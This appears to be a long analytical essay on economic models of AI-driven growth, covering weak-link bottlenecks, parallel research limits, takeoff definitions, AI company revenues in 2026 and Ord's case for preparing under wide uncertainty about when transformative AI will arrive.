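The six-year result also depends on how the simulation models software's effect on everything else. It uses a Cobb-Douglas form, in which the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one. Under that assumption, an unlimited supply of even a minor input makes total output unlimited. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out bottlenecks, which they consider an important feature of the economics of AI.

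### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti put bottlenecks at the centre of their model. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) illustrates the idea with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made a rubber seal brittle. Better engines would not have saved it. Similarly, an economy with excellent software may still be held back by a shortage of electricians.

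With σ as the elasticity of substitution, Jones and Tonetti combine the tasks as

Y = (Σ aᵢ × Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where Y is total output, Yᵢ is the output of each task, and aᵢ is its importance. When σ is below one, the exponent on each Yᵢ is negative. As a task becomes unlimited, its term therefore falls to zero. In a competitive economy, that term's part of the sum equals the task's share s of total output, so 1 − s of the sum remains. Total output is multiplied by

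(1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

If σ = 0.5, an unlimited supply of software would make the US economy only about 2% larger, because software accounts for about 2% of output. The same arithmetic applies to a driver who spends 2% of a journey at a toll booth. Removing the booth raises the average speed by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.98, or about 2%, because the rest of the journey takes as long as before.

The table shows how strongly the result depends on σ.

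| Share that becomes unlimited | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third (cognitive work) | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti put cognitive work's share of income at one third, because labour earns about two-thirds of income and they assume that half of that work is cognitive. With their elasticity of 0.3, the gain in output is under 20%. Conversable Economist reports a 19% gain from an article by Jones, but that figure is for AI that replaces half of all inputs, and the formula gives it when the elasticity is 0.2.

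This calculation is too pessimistic as a forecast because it holds the rest of the economy fixed. It assumes the displaced office workers stay idle. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already in them, those jobs would have twice as many workers, and the gain at σ = 0.3 would be 48% instead of 19%. The calculation also leaves out any inventions that unlimited cognitive work might produce.

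How fast the economy grows during the change also depends on how quickly a one-off gain arrives. A 19% gain spread over 20 years adds less than one percentage point to annual growth. Over two years, it would add about nine. At the same elasticity, automating 95% of the economy within six years would mean growth of about 24% a year for that period, even though weak links would limit final output to less than four times its starting level.

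### How fast the weak links disappear

Jones and Tonetti use the past to estimate the speed of automation. They asked ChatGPT's research tool to list essential tasks in several industries and judge how far machines had taken over each one at different dates. Across private business, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. The human share fell from 67% to 19%, a decline of about 1.7% a year.

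Jones and Tonetti infer that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most of the benefit of automation comes from this difference, because each newly automated task begins to improve faster. If automation had stopped in 1950, at least 87% of later productivity growth in private business would have been lost. They rightly call their measurement "heroic", because if the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, the difference could be as low as 0.1 points.

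Their model of the future also has a feedback loop, in which output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. In one simulation, automation continues as it has in private business. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as they have in the computer industry, where the difference is 9.5 points a year.

In the March 2026 draft's slow simulation, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are just 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the fast simulation, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones (2026) showed somewhat higher results in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk at Stanford in May, with the slow path rising from 2.0% to 3.0% at the last date marked and the fast path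 reaching 13.0%. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) dates the 13% growth to 2040.

In the fast simulation, weak links delay the explosion but don't prevent it. The feedback strength in the March draft corresponds to a B of 1.06, and growth starts at 4.2%, so the formula for the time to infinity gives about 23 years. The full simulation takes about 40 years because people must still do some tasks for much of that time.

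The slow simulation is less reassuring to sceptics than its growth figures for this century suggest. Its feedback strength is 0.95, and anything above 1 is explosive. With 1% annual population growth, the economy's growth rate approaches 0.95 × 0.01 ÷ (1 − 0.95), or 19% a year, though extremely slowly. If the feedback strength were 0.90, the long-run rate would be 9%, so a small error in the estimate greatly changes the forecast for the distant future.

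AI could bring rapid change of other kinds even if growth is slow. Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the dangers forward, because damaging a single link can cause great harm. In his example, a criminal could use an AI system superb at software engineering to attack the financial system long before AI can do most jobs.

### Objections to the assumed speed

The blogger Bayesian Investor largely accepts the model's structure but expects at least 30% growth by 2040, and thinks general-purpose robots will match typical human workers around the end of this decade. Jones and Tonetti, by contrast, give examples of work that seems likely to need people for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, or helping a confused patient with dementia through the night. If robots could do the essential tasks of this kind by about 2030,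 the elasticity between human and machine tasks would soon cease to matter, and the remaining weak links would be inputs such as energy.

The historical data can't refute this, since the series end between 2017 and 2023. But the blogger's main evidence is the trend in METR's time horizons, which comes from tasks done on computers. Applying that trend to plumbing or nursing requires assuming that progress in software carries over to physical work and that factories can build enough robots. A forecaster could accept rapid progress in software research and still expect physical tasks to hold growth back for decades.

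Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model has a single stock of ideas that improves machines across all tasks, so it can't represent AI research that mainly improves AI. Inventors in the model also can't concentrate on the tasks that limit growth, even though the rewards for automating those tasks would be greatest. Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers would grow with investment in AI.

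The missing loop within AI research is a serious omission because the six-year simulation depends on it. The point about directing innovation is weaker. Businesses have always had reasons to automate expensive work, so the historical rate of 1.7% a year already reflects those incentives to some extent. To raise that rate, AI would have to make it easier to act on those incentives. Digital workers could do that for office jobs, but not for physical work such as rewiring a building. Coey acknowledges that proposing extensions is much easier than building a model with them.

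### How many researchers can work at once

Both groups of economists assume that more research effort always speeds up progress, even if each extra researcher adds less than the one before. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) doubts that more effort always helps. Two research teams that write the same paper have produced only one useful paper, whereas two factories that make the same car produce twice as many cars as one.

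His example is a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They have to find possible improvements, install them, test them, and use the results to decide what to try next. If a project needs ten rounds of testing and each takes a month, it lasts at least ten months, whether ten researchers or ten million work on it. A good simulator might cut each round to a day, but someone has to develop it first.

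Trammell therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, meaning tools that let more researchers work usefully at the same time. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents is one example. He considers three possibilities once AI has automated research:

- If these tools improve at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the usual models hold and an explosion can go ahead at full speed.
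- If they improve more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
- If they improve only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

A steady but higher growth rate would be a new growth regime in Hanson's sense.

Historical data probably can't show which of these possibilities is right. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, so we can learn little from the past about what happens when researchers become abundant. AI systems have some advantages as researchers, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and results immediately. But copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly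 than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. This would show at what point extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work, and whether better coordination moves that point. Researchers have hardly studied the question, although the answer could determine whether a software explosion lasts a few years or much longer.

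### Whether the current feedback sustains itself

METR's report on Anthropic suggests that AI already speeds up AI research. But this feedback loop would sustain itself only if progress kept accelerating without more chips or people, and a single speed-up doesn't show that it would.

The same equation can be applied roughly to software research. Suppose AI does a fraction f of the work, and each improvement in efficiency allows developers to run proportionally more AI researchers on the same chips. Progress then accelerates on its own only if f × λ/β is greater than one. AI must therefore do more than two-thirds of the research if λ/β in software is 1.5, and more than 83% if it is 1.2. If λ/β is below one, progress would not accelerate on its own even with complete automation.

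This test assumes an elasticity of one between human and AI research tasks and no limit on parallel work, so the real requirement could be higher. A company could also report ever faster research without having reached the threshold, because developers are adding hardware rapidly. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. Separating the effect of better AI researchers from that of more chips would require data on how progress responds when computing power stays fixed.

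Trammell thinks past trends can show that the loop will not explode on fixed inputs, but not that it will. It will not explode if the quality of algorithms has grown more slowly than the research effort behind it. If quality has grown faster, an explosion is possible, but the outcome also depends on how many researchers can work in parallel.

### Six years or many decades

The published simulations differ so much because they combine several different assumptions.

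| Assumption | Six-year simulation | Jones and Tonetti |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between tasks | 1 | 0.3 in the March draft |
| Speed of automation | AI does all software research from the start | Machines take over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks a year at first, or 4% in the fast case |
| Returns to research | Differ by sector, and are high in software and hardware | λ/β of one third for a single stock of ideas |
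| Limit on parallel research | None | None |

The elasticity matters most while people still do a substantial part of the work. An unlimited supply of software can cause explosive growth across the whole economy if the elasticity is one, but adds less than 1% to output if it is 0.3. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if machines take over new tasks fast enough. The speed of automation outside software is therefore at least as important as the elasticity, and much less certain than the speed of progress in software.

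Automation of the final tasks is even harder to forecast. Jones and Tonetti compare two versions of the slow simulation, whose growth paths are indistinguishable for the first 75 years. In one, 3% of tasks always need people, and growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at those tasks. In the other, machines eventually do everything, and growth explodes.

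## Whether a new growth regime would give warning

Hanson notes that a new growth regime might exist on a small scale well before it noticeably affects total growth. An observer could recognise it by its speed, because it would already be growing at roughly the rate that the whole economy would later reach. Farming seems to fit this description, since the number of people living on domesticated plants and animals appears to have grown exponentially for several thousand years before about 5000 BC, when farming overtook hunting in his model.

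Nobody measured world economic growth during the agricultural or industrial revolutions. Today investors and statisticians follow new industries closely, so they might notice a new growth regime years before it changed world growth. How much warning they had would depend mainly on how fast the new sector grew.

### A sector that doubles every year

Suppose, for illustration, that 99.9% of the economy grows by 3% a year, while a new sector makes up the other 0.1% and doubles every year. Total growth is the average of the two rates, weighted by each sector's share of output.

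| Years from the start | New sector's share | Growth of total output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| 3.5 | 1% | 4.0% |
| 7.1 | 10% | 12.7% |
| 10.4 | 50% | 51.5% |

The new sector grows at the same rate throughout, but total growth rises by less than one percentage point in the first three and a half years and by almost 39 points in the last three years or so. Someone who looked only at total output would see growth barely change for years and then rise abruptly.

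The next table varies how fast the sector grows. Growth in total output counts as unusual from 5% and explosive from 30%.

| New sector's output each year | Years until total growth passes 5% | Further years until it passes 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Grows by 50% | 10.1 | 9.1 |
| Doubles | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Triples | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Grows tenfold | 0.4 | 1.2 |

If the doubling sector starts at 0.01% of output instead of 0.1%, both dates come about three and a half years later, but the gap between them is still 4.4 years. A smaller start gives more warning only to people who are watching the sector itself.

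### Which doubling comes first

AI forecasters use "takeoff" to mean the transition from AI that has little influence on the world to AI that has overwhelming influence. Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if a complete four-year period in which world output doubles comes before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires average growth of 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be far faster than anything in the economic record.

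*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a post on an online forum, objects that AI could develop gradually and still barely affect world output until just before it became transformative. Christiano replied with a two-sector model in which AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is AI output plus human output. Suppose AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 100% to 300% of human output. In the four years before that, AI output rises from about 1% to 100% of human output, which alone nearly doubles the total, and human output grows too. The four-year doubling comes first, so takeoff is slow.

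If the old economy grows by 3% a year, the boundary is about 3.2-fold annual growth in AI output. Christiano thought AI output was growing more than threefold a year when he replied, and he had raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50%. Almost all of that probability was for cases close to the boundary.

He expected takeoff to be slower than in this simple model because people and AI would partly complement each other, computers and experiments would not multiply as quickly as AI workers, and investment could not keep rising at its recent pace. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, he had described a more gradual takeoff, in which the automated part of the economy doubles every one to two years. When the automated part reaches a tenth of the economy, it adds about 5 percentage points to annual growth, and one or two years later it adds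 10.

Christiano's definition and the post's objection are compatible. In the tripling example, takeoff barely counts as slow, but total growth passes 5% only 2.6 years before it becomes explosive. A government that waited until growth looked unusual would have less time to respond than a single term of office in most countries.

Kokotajlo applied a scaled version of the definition to history in an analysis for AI Impacts. He checked whether world output had ever doubled in some number of years without having doubled earlier in four times as many years or fewer. He found one apparent case, a 1,000-year doubling between 4000 and 3000 BC, and a second, less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming. The industrial revolution was not such a case, because slower doublings preceded its faster ones. The farming result is weak because it relies on the same sparse guesses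 about ancient population as most other work on the period.

### How large the AI industry is

AI's share of the world economy is still small. In December 2026, The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports* put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $50 billion at the end of November. The figure comes from unnamed sources, and Reuters could not verify it. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion* cites Anthropic's stock-market filing, which put its annualized revenue at $81 billion on 31 October.

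Neither number is audited revenue for a year. OpenAI's measure combines active subscriptions with a projection of recent use over a full year, according to Infobae's *OpenAI esperaba llegar a 70.000 millones de dólares* (2026). Such figures can differ widely. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI was nearing $70 billion, but the company told investors that month that the figure was about $50 billion.

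The table compares these amounts with a world economy of $100 trillion, a round number somewhat below the actual total. It also includes the two companies' spending commitments. OpenAI has committed about $750 billion to computing up to the end of the decade. Anthropic has committed to spend $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion is due within 12 months, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*.

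| Measure | Dollars a year | Share of $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI revenue run rate | 50 billion | 0.05% |
| Anthropic revenue run rate | 81 billion | 0.08% |
| OpenAI computing commitments, spread over four years | about 190 billion | 0.19% |
| Anthropic commitments due within a year | 71 billion | 0.07% |

The two companies' combined run rate is about 0.13% of world output, close to the new sector's initial share in the illustrative example. The companies have grown much faster than that sector does. *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 14 times what it was a year earlier.

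More recent growth has been slower. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* reports that Anthropic's revenue rose by around 47% in the third quarter, after more than 140% in the second. OpenAI's run rate did not grow between September and November. A quarterly rise of 47% still multiplies revenue by 4.7 in a year. If the two companies' combined revenue grew at that pace, it would go from 0.13% to 10% of world output in about three years. If it doubled each year, reaching 10% would take nearly seven years.

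Businesses are also adopting AI quickly. Anthropic had 11,900 customers that each paid it at least $100,000 over the year to September, up from just over 1,500 at the end of 2025. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users. That implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users, a number that can grow only about sevenfold before it includes everyone alive. Adoption figures would therefore level off even if AI's effect on output were only beginning.

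Total output growth does not yet show a new regime. This year's expected growth of 3.1% happens to match the starting rate in the example, but nobody could distinguish it from the 3.0% growth of an economy without the new sector.

### Revenue, investment and value added

World product counts the value each business adds, not its total sales. Suppose a cloud company sells $60 of computing to an AI company, which sells a $100 service to a law firm, which charges its client $300. Sales total $460, but output is $300, of which the AI company contributes $40. Adding up the revenue of AI developers, cloud companies and chip makers would count the same computing several times.

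Value added is roughly operating profit plus wages and the wear on a company's equipment. In the third quarter, OpenAI reportedly made an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion. Unless its wages and wear on equipment came to more than $10.9 billion, its value added was negative by this measure, even though its revenue rose by almost half that quarter. National accounts also treat some research as investment, which would raise OpenAI's figure. Anthropic's operating loss was $567 million on $17 billion of revenue, so its value added was almost certainly positive.

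The two companies' revenues aren't fully comparable either. According to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a Russian news article, Anthropic counts all its sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. If a partner sold $100 of AI services and kept $20, Anthropic would report $100 in revenue, while OpenAI might report $80.

Revenue can also understate how fast a sector is growing. If AI companies halve their prices and customers use four times as much, revenue only doubles. If the sector starts at 0.13% of world output, the extra use adds about 0.4 percentage points to real growth, but statisticians who missed the fall in prices would record only 0.13 points.

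Investment is also a poor guide because a new data centre counts towards output when it is built, whether or not anyone later finds a good use for it. A construction boom could therefore raise growth for a few years without a new growth regime, then lower it when the building stopped. Promised spending is even less informative, because it covers many years and partly depends on money that companies don't yet have. OpenAI's spending commitments are about 15 times its current annualized revenue. Some of the money also flows back to the companies that invested it. Amazon and Google are among Anthropic's largest shareholders, and Anthropic has promised to spend more than $200 billion on their cloud services.

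Christiano thought the biggest question was how large AI revenue would become before AI was transformative. He considered a slow takeoff very likely if revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars a year. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, he thought the likelihood of a slow takeoff would depend largely on how much value one gave to speculative investment in AI. The two companies' revenue is now in that lower range. Their combined run rate would have to grow about 75-fold to reach $10 trillion, which would take a little over six years if it doubled every year.

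### Fast sectors that slowed down

Most fast-growing sectors never change the growth rate of the whole economy. Hanson writes that such processes "almost always slow down" because the size of the total economy limits them. Anyone who treated every fast-growing sector as the start of a new regime would raise many false alarms.

Computing is the best example. Conversable Economist cites Jones's estimate that a desktop computer is now about 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, an increase of around 40% a year. In the two-sector example, a sector that started at 0.1% of the economy and grew this fast would make up half of it within 23 years. But software is still a small part of US output, and growth in average incomes has not sped up. Computing became so cheap that its share of spending stayed small, and it couldn't replace most of the other things people buy.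 The two-sector example leaves out both effects because it values the new sector's output at constant prices and adds it to everything else. If AI meets weak links, it could follow the same path.

In the discussion of Garfinkel's essay, one participant argued that most industries grow quickly at first, then level off and often decline. Christiano answered that adoption follows this curve because it has an upper limit, but that productivity in many industries has improved fairly steadily for decades. Both can be right about AI. Its revenue is limited by what customers have to spend, unless it also makes the rest of the economy richer. That effect would distinguish a new growth regime from an ordinary successful industry, but revenue figures alone can't show whether AI has it.

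OpenAI's results show how hard it is to spot a lasting slowdown in time. In late April 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had missed its internal targets for users and revenue. Revenue rose by nearly half in the third quarter, but then the run rate stopped growing for two months and ended November almost 20% below the company's expectations. Anyone who declared a plateau in April would have been wrong by September, and two flat months after a disappointing new model are not enough evidence to declare one now.

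### Statistics that arrive late

Official figures for output come out weeks or months after the period they describe, and agencies revise them for years. If it takes a year to publish and confirm a change in growth, and an economy's new sector doubles every year, growth reaches 30% about 3.4 years after growth of 5% is confirmed. If the sector grows tenfold a year, the gap is only about two months.

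One year of 5% growth would not be convincing evidence of a new regime, because it could be a recovery from an earlier fall. World output grew by around 6% in 2021 as it recovered from the pandemic. Kokotajlo found a much older example, in which world output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had fallen during the two centuries before. Economists would reasonably want several years of unusual growth before concluding that a new regime had begun, and in the faster examples they would not have that long.

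Company data arrive sooner. Anthropic's filing gave its October run rate within weeks. A sharp rise in AI's share of world spending would be visible long before it raised total growth. However, OpenAI is still private, and much of what outsiders know about its finances comes from leaks.

### Danger before growth

AI could become dangerous while its share of world output was still tiny, because the danger may depend on what a single system can do rather than on how much work AI does for paying customers. A developer could also keep its most capable system for its own use, in which case it would earn no revenue.

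AI could advance further in research than in any other activity without showing up in the economic figures. Christiano points out that few people work on AI research, but a large share of AI systems might. If half of all AI work went into improving AI, progress could speed up significantly once AI did the work of millions of people, well before it matched the billions in the human workforce. National accounts usually value a company's in-house research at what it costs, so they would record little of the benefit if AI made that research much cheaper.

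Such a feedback loop would also shorten the warning from total output, because the new sector's growth would accelerate. Suppose the sector starts at 0.1% of the economy and its output doubles in the first year, triples in the second, grows fourfold in the third, and so on. Total growth over the first five years would be 3.1%, 3.4%, 4.7%, 11.5% and 51%. This would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition. Statisticians would publish each year's figure during the following year, so the 11.5% figure would appear during the year of 51% growth.

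## Preparing without a date

The case for expecting sudden jumps in growth ends with the advice to prepare for the next jump instead of predicting its date. But some preparations take months and others take decades, and money spent on one can't be spent on another, so a government that accepts the advice still has to decide what to start first. Ord's *Broad Timelines* is a careful attempt to plan under this kind of uncertainty. It still makes a forecast, but one that covers a very wide range of dates.

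### Why the range is so wide

Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years. That leaves about a 10% chance that it arrives before the spring of 2029 and another 10% that it takes more than a century. He argues that informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range. A forecaster with a narrow range has to assume that equally well-informed people who expect a different date are almost certainly wrong. Many experts also have wide ranges. As an example, Ord cites Kokotajlo's forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050.

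The same forecast gave a 28% chance that transformative AI would arrive in the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later. By this forecast, a government that planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

The disagreement between experts is weaker evidence than Ord suggests, because many of them are forecasting different events. The wide range within each expert's own forecast is harder to dismiss. Even Kokotajlo thought there was a one in ten chance that the event he was forecasting was more than 25 years away.

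### Why uncertainty is no reason to wait

Taking uncertainty about the date of transformative AI seriously means planning for early and late dates together. Ord criticises ministers who hear that the date is uncertain and then pick whichever credible date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as before, reasoning that the experts must also find it credible that it won't erupt.

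He also doesn't think governments can wait until the date is clear. The uncertainty will probably last until the events have begun, when governments will only be able to respond hastily and bluntly. He has since extended the volcano example. If the eruption may come within a year, the town needs an evacuation plan, because it has no time to build earthworks to divert the lava. If the eruption may be ten years away, the town would be foolish to write the plan and never start on the earthworks.

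This argument is strongest for slow measures. Delay is harmless if a measure can be completed within the warning period. For example, if an AI sector doubled every year, world growth would become unusual a little over four years before it became explosive. A government could write an emergency plan in that time but could not train a generation of specialists. AI might also become dangerous before explosive growth began.

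Ord recommends hedging against early arrival by giving it somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. He thinks governments, universities and civil society hedge far too little. He thinks people who already work on the risks of AI may hedge too much, but he isn't sure because nobody has a full picture of their work.

### Why long projects keep most of their value

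After publishing *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's survival, Ord long believed there was no time to write another. He now thinks he gave this concern too much weight. A book takes about five years to have an effect, including writing, publishing delays and a year or more for people to read it. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the risk of being too late reduces the book's expected value by only about 20%.

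By the same reasoning, a project that would take 12 years, until about Ord's median date, keeps half its expected value. It would still be better than a quick project less than half as good. This calculation somewhat overstates the value of long projects, because it gives full value to one finished a week before transformative AI arrives.

Some long projects also grow over time. In 2009 Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income to help people in the poorest countries. It now has more than 10,000 members, and he estimates that they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. He chose this example knowing how it turned out, and most new organisations don't grow like that. Still, ruling out every slow project would mean missing the few that grow this much.

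Ord acknowledges that an extra person's direct work on AI safety and governance probably matters more today than it will later, because few people work on them now. In some cases this is a stronger reason for choosing a quick project than the risk of finishing too late. He guesses that when someone's best option would otherwise be a project that takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for these considerations.

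### Three measures under three dates

A small example shows which decisions depend on the date. The payoffs in this table are invented. Each is a measure's benefit minus its cost, in arbitrary units, and a measure that isn't ready in time has no benefit. For simplicity, transformative AI does not arrive within the first year.

| Measure | Ready after | Cost | AI arrives before 2031 | 2031–2038 | After 2038 |
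|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency plan, updated every year | 1 year | 1 | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| Training specialists | 5 years | 4 | −4 | +8 | +8 |
| Securing today's AI systems | 1 year | 4 | +8 | 0 | −4 |

The emergency plan is useful whenever AI arrives, so a government can adopt it without a forecast. The usefulness of the other two measures depends on the date. Training specialists achieves nothing if AI arrives before they finish, and security designed for today's systems loses its value as the technology changes.

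Choosing between these two requires probabilities. Ord's figures imply about a 20% chance of arrival before 2031, 30% between 2031 and 2038, and 50% afterwards. With those odds, training has an expected payoff of 0.2 × (−4) + 0.8 × 8, or +5.6, and the security programme has an expected payoff of 0.2 × 8 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × (−4), or −0.4.

The main objection to preparing instead of predicting is that choosing one measure over another requires at least an implicit forecast. A government that refuses to state any probabilities will probably spend as if the future will look like the present, which is also a forecast.

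The best reply is that many choices need only a rough forecast. In the example, training is worthwhile if the chance of arrival before 2031 is below two-thirds. In the forecast Ord cites, Kokotajlo put that chance at a little over one half, so both men should favour training even though their medians are eight years apart. They would disagree about the security programme, which has an expected payoff of at least +3 on Kokotajlo's odds because he thought early arrival much more likely.

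New evidence can also change one decision without changing the other. Suppose the speed-up in AI research that METR reported in November is three times as likely in a world where transformative AI arrives before 2031 as in one where it doesn't. Ord's 20% probability of arrival before 2031 would then rise to 43%. The payoff from the security programme would rise from −0.4 to +2.0, while the payoff from training would still be positive, at +2.9. To reject training, a planner would have to be nearly as confident of early arrival as the AI Futures forecasters have become.

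More precise dates are of limited use when the payoffs are so uncertain. If trained specialists were half as useful as the table assumes, the highest acceptable chance of early arrival would fall from two-thirds to one-third. A planner can also hedge through the payoffs, without exaggerating the chance of early arrival. If the security programme were worth 11 units instead of 8 in the early case, because so little else would be ready, it would slightly more than break even at Ord's 20%, by 0.2 units.

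### What people have to do beforehand

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue against the all-or-nothing view that there is little point in preparing for most effects of powerful AI, even if it is coming soon. On this view, preparation won't help if developers fail to align the AI, and if they succeed, the AI can solve the remaining problems better than people could today. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI that can replace human researchers to bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

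To show why that would be hard to manage, they imagine the changes of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. People would not speed up along with technology, and many institutions have fixed schedules. For example, the American drug regulator must give at least 15 days' notice of its advisory meetings. This may be why a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results.

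They agree that some work can wait. If AI will soon speed up drug discovery, extra money spent now on searching for drugs without it helps only for the short time until then. But other problems will arise before AI can handle them. For example, a small group could use moderately capable AI to take over a country, and a more powerful system built later could not undo the takeover, because the same group would control it.

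Some opportunities also close early. Countries are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027. The last important space treaty has barely changed in nearly 60 years. Treaties take years to negotiate, and officials need time to learn the subject. Politicians and chief executives typically hold their posts for years, so whoever holds those posts when the transition begins will probably make many of the important decisions.

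Their most interesting example is a bargain that is possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose one country has a 20% chance of ending up with all the power that advanced AI brings. It would probably prefer a guaranteed 20% share, since ending up with nothing is much worse than having only a part. The United States and China could therefore both gain from agreeing now to share the benefits and respect each other's sovereignty, but once one of them has won, it has no reason to agree.

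But the winner would also have little reason to keep an earlier promise, and might have enough power to break it safely. MacAskill and Moorhouse say only that a binding agreement is possible in principle. Such an agreement would need a means of enforcement that still works after one side has won, and designing one is work for the years beforehand.

Many preparations may have to be finished before transformative AI arrives. For example, people may agree to share power only until it becomes clear who is ahead, which could be years earlier. The time available for this kind of work may therefore be shorter than forecasts of AI's arrival suggest.

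They also suggest spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, testing AI tools that help people make decisions, and removing purchasing rules that would stop governments from using advanced AI in an emergency. These steps seem useful across a wide range of arrival dates. Laws about property in space or the rights of digital beings are riskier, because lawmakers would be writing them for things that don't yet exist.

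### The costs of acting too early

Wasted effort is the simplest harm, and the table includes it. Loss of credibility is harder to measure. Ord thinks most people treat a forecast year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. *AI 2027* was meant as an illustration, but many news outlets reported it as a precise prediction. Ord expects some people to treat concerns about AI as discredited if 2027 passes without a transformation. People who warn about AI would then have less influence in the 2030s, when he thinks transformative AI is more likely to arrive.

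Giving a range instead of a year reduces this danger, but a forecast of 3 to 100 years is almost impossible to prove wrong. Forecasters can address both problems by publishing a probability for each period and stating in advance what evidence would change those probabilities.

Rules written early may also be unsuited to the technology and conditions that exist later. American limits on chip exports to China could slow Chinese AI if the critical period comes soon. But by 2035, China would have had 13 years of extra incentive to build its own chip industry, and Ord thinks the limits may well have backfired by then. The officials who drafted them considered this danger but focused on earlier dates. Ord also notes that the large language models behind today's AI did not exist nine years ago.

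An OpenAI proposal shows how a rule could become outdated. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI called for shared standards that would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each successive level of ability. OpenAI would define those levels mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). A perplexity of eight means that the model is on average as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options.

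Perplexity is easy to compare between models, but a model can become more useful through better tools and methods that developers add after its main training. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an informal estimate by Anthropic that such additions tripled efficiency each year. If most future progress came from them, a limit based on perplexity could miss it. OpenAI's proposal to use other tests alongside perplexity would help, and lawmakers could also require a review every year or two.

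Acting early also means acting with less evidence. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saw little sense in 2023 proposals to slow AI down because he thought the models of that time were too weak to reveal much about how dangerous ones would behave. By September 2026 he considered the situation totally different. A lack of evidence is a reasonable argument for delaying detailed rules, but not for delaying the tests and inspections that would provide the evidence, since those take time to develop.

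### Whether people can choose the date

The mayor in Ord's example can't postpone the eruption. Nobody could have postponed the agricultural or industrial revolution either, because both came from the separate decisions of huge numbers of people, few of whom knew where those decisions were leading. By contrast, a handful of companies train today's most advanced AI systems. Their leaders openly discuss what may follow, and in 2026 some of these companies deliberately slowed down.

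OpenAI announced in August that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that the pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, on models intended for release. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold at the time. In September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, which it says puts it at a real competitive disadvantage.

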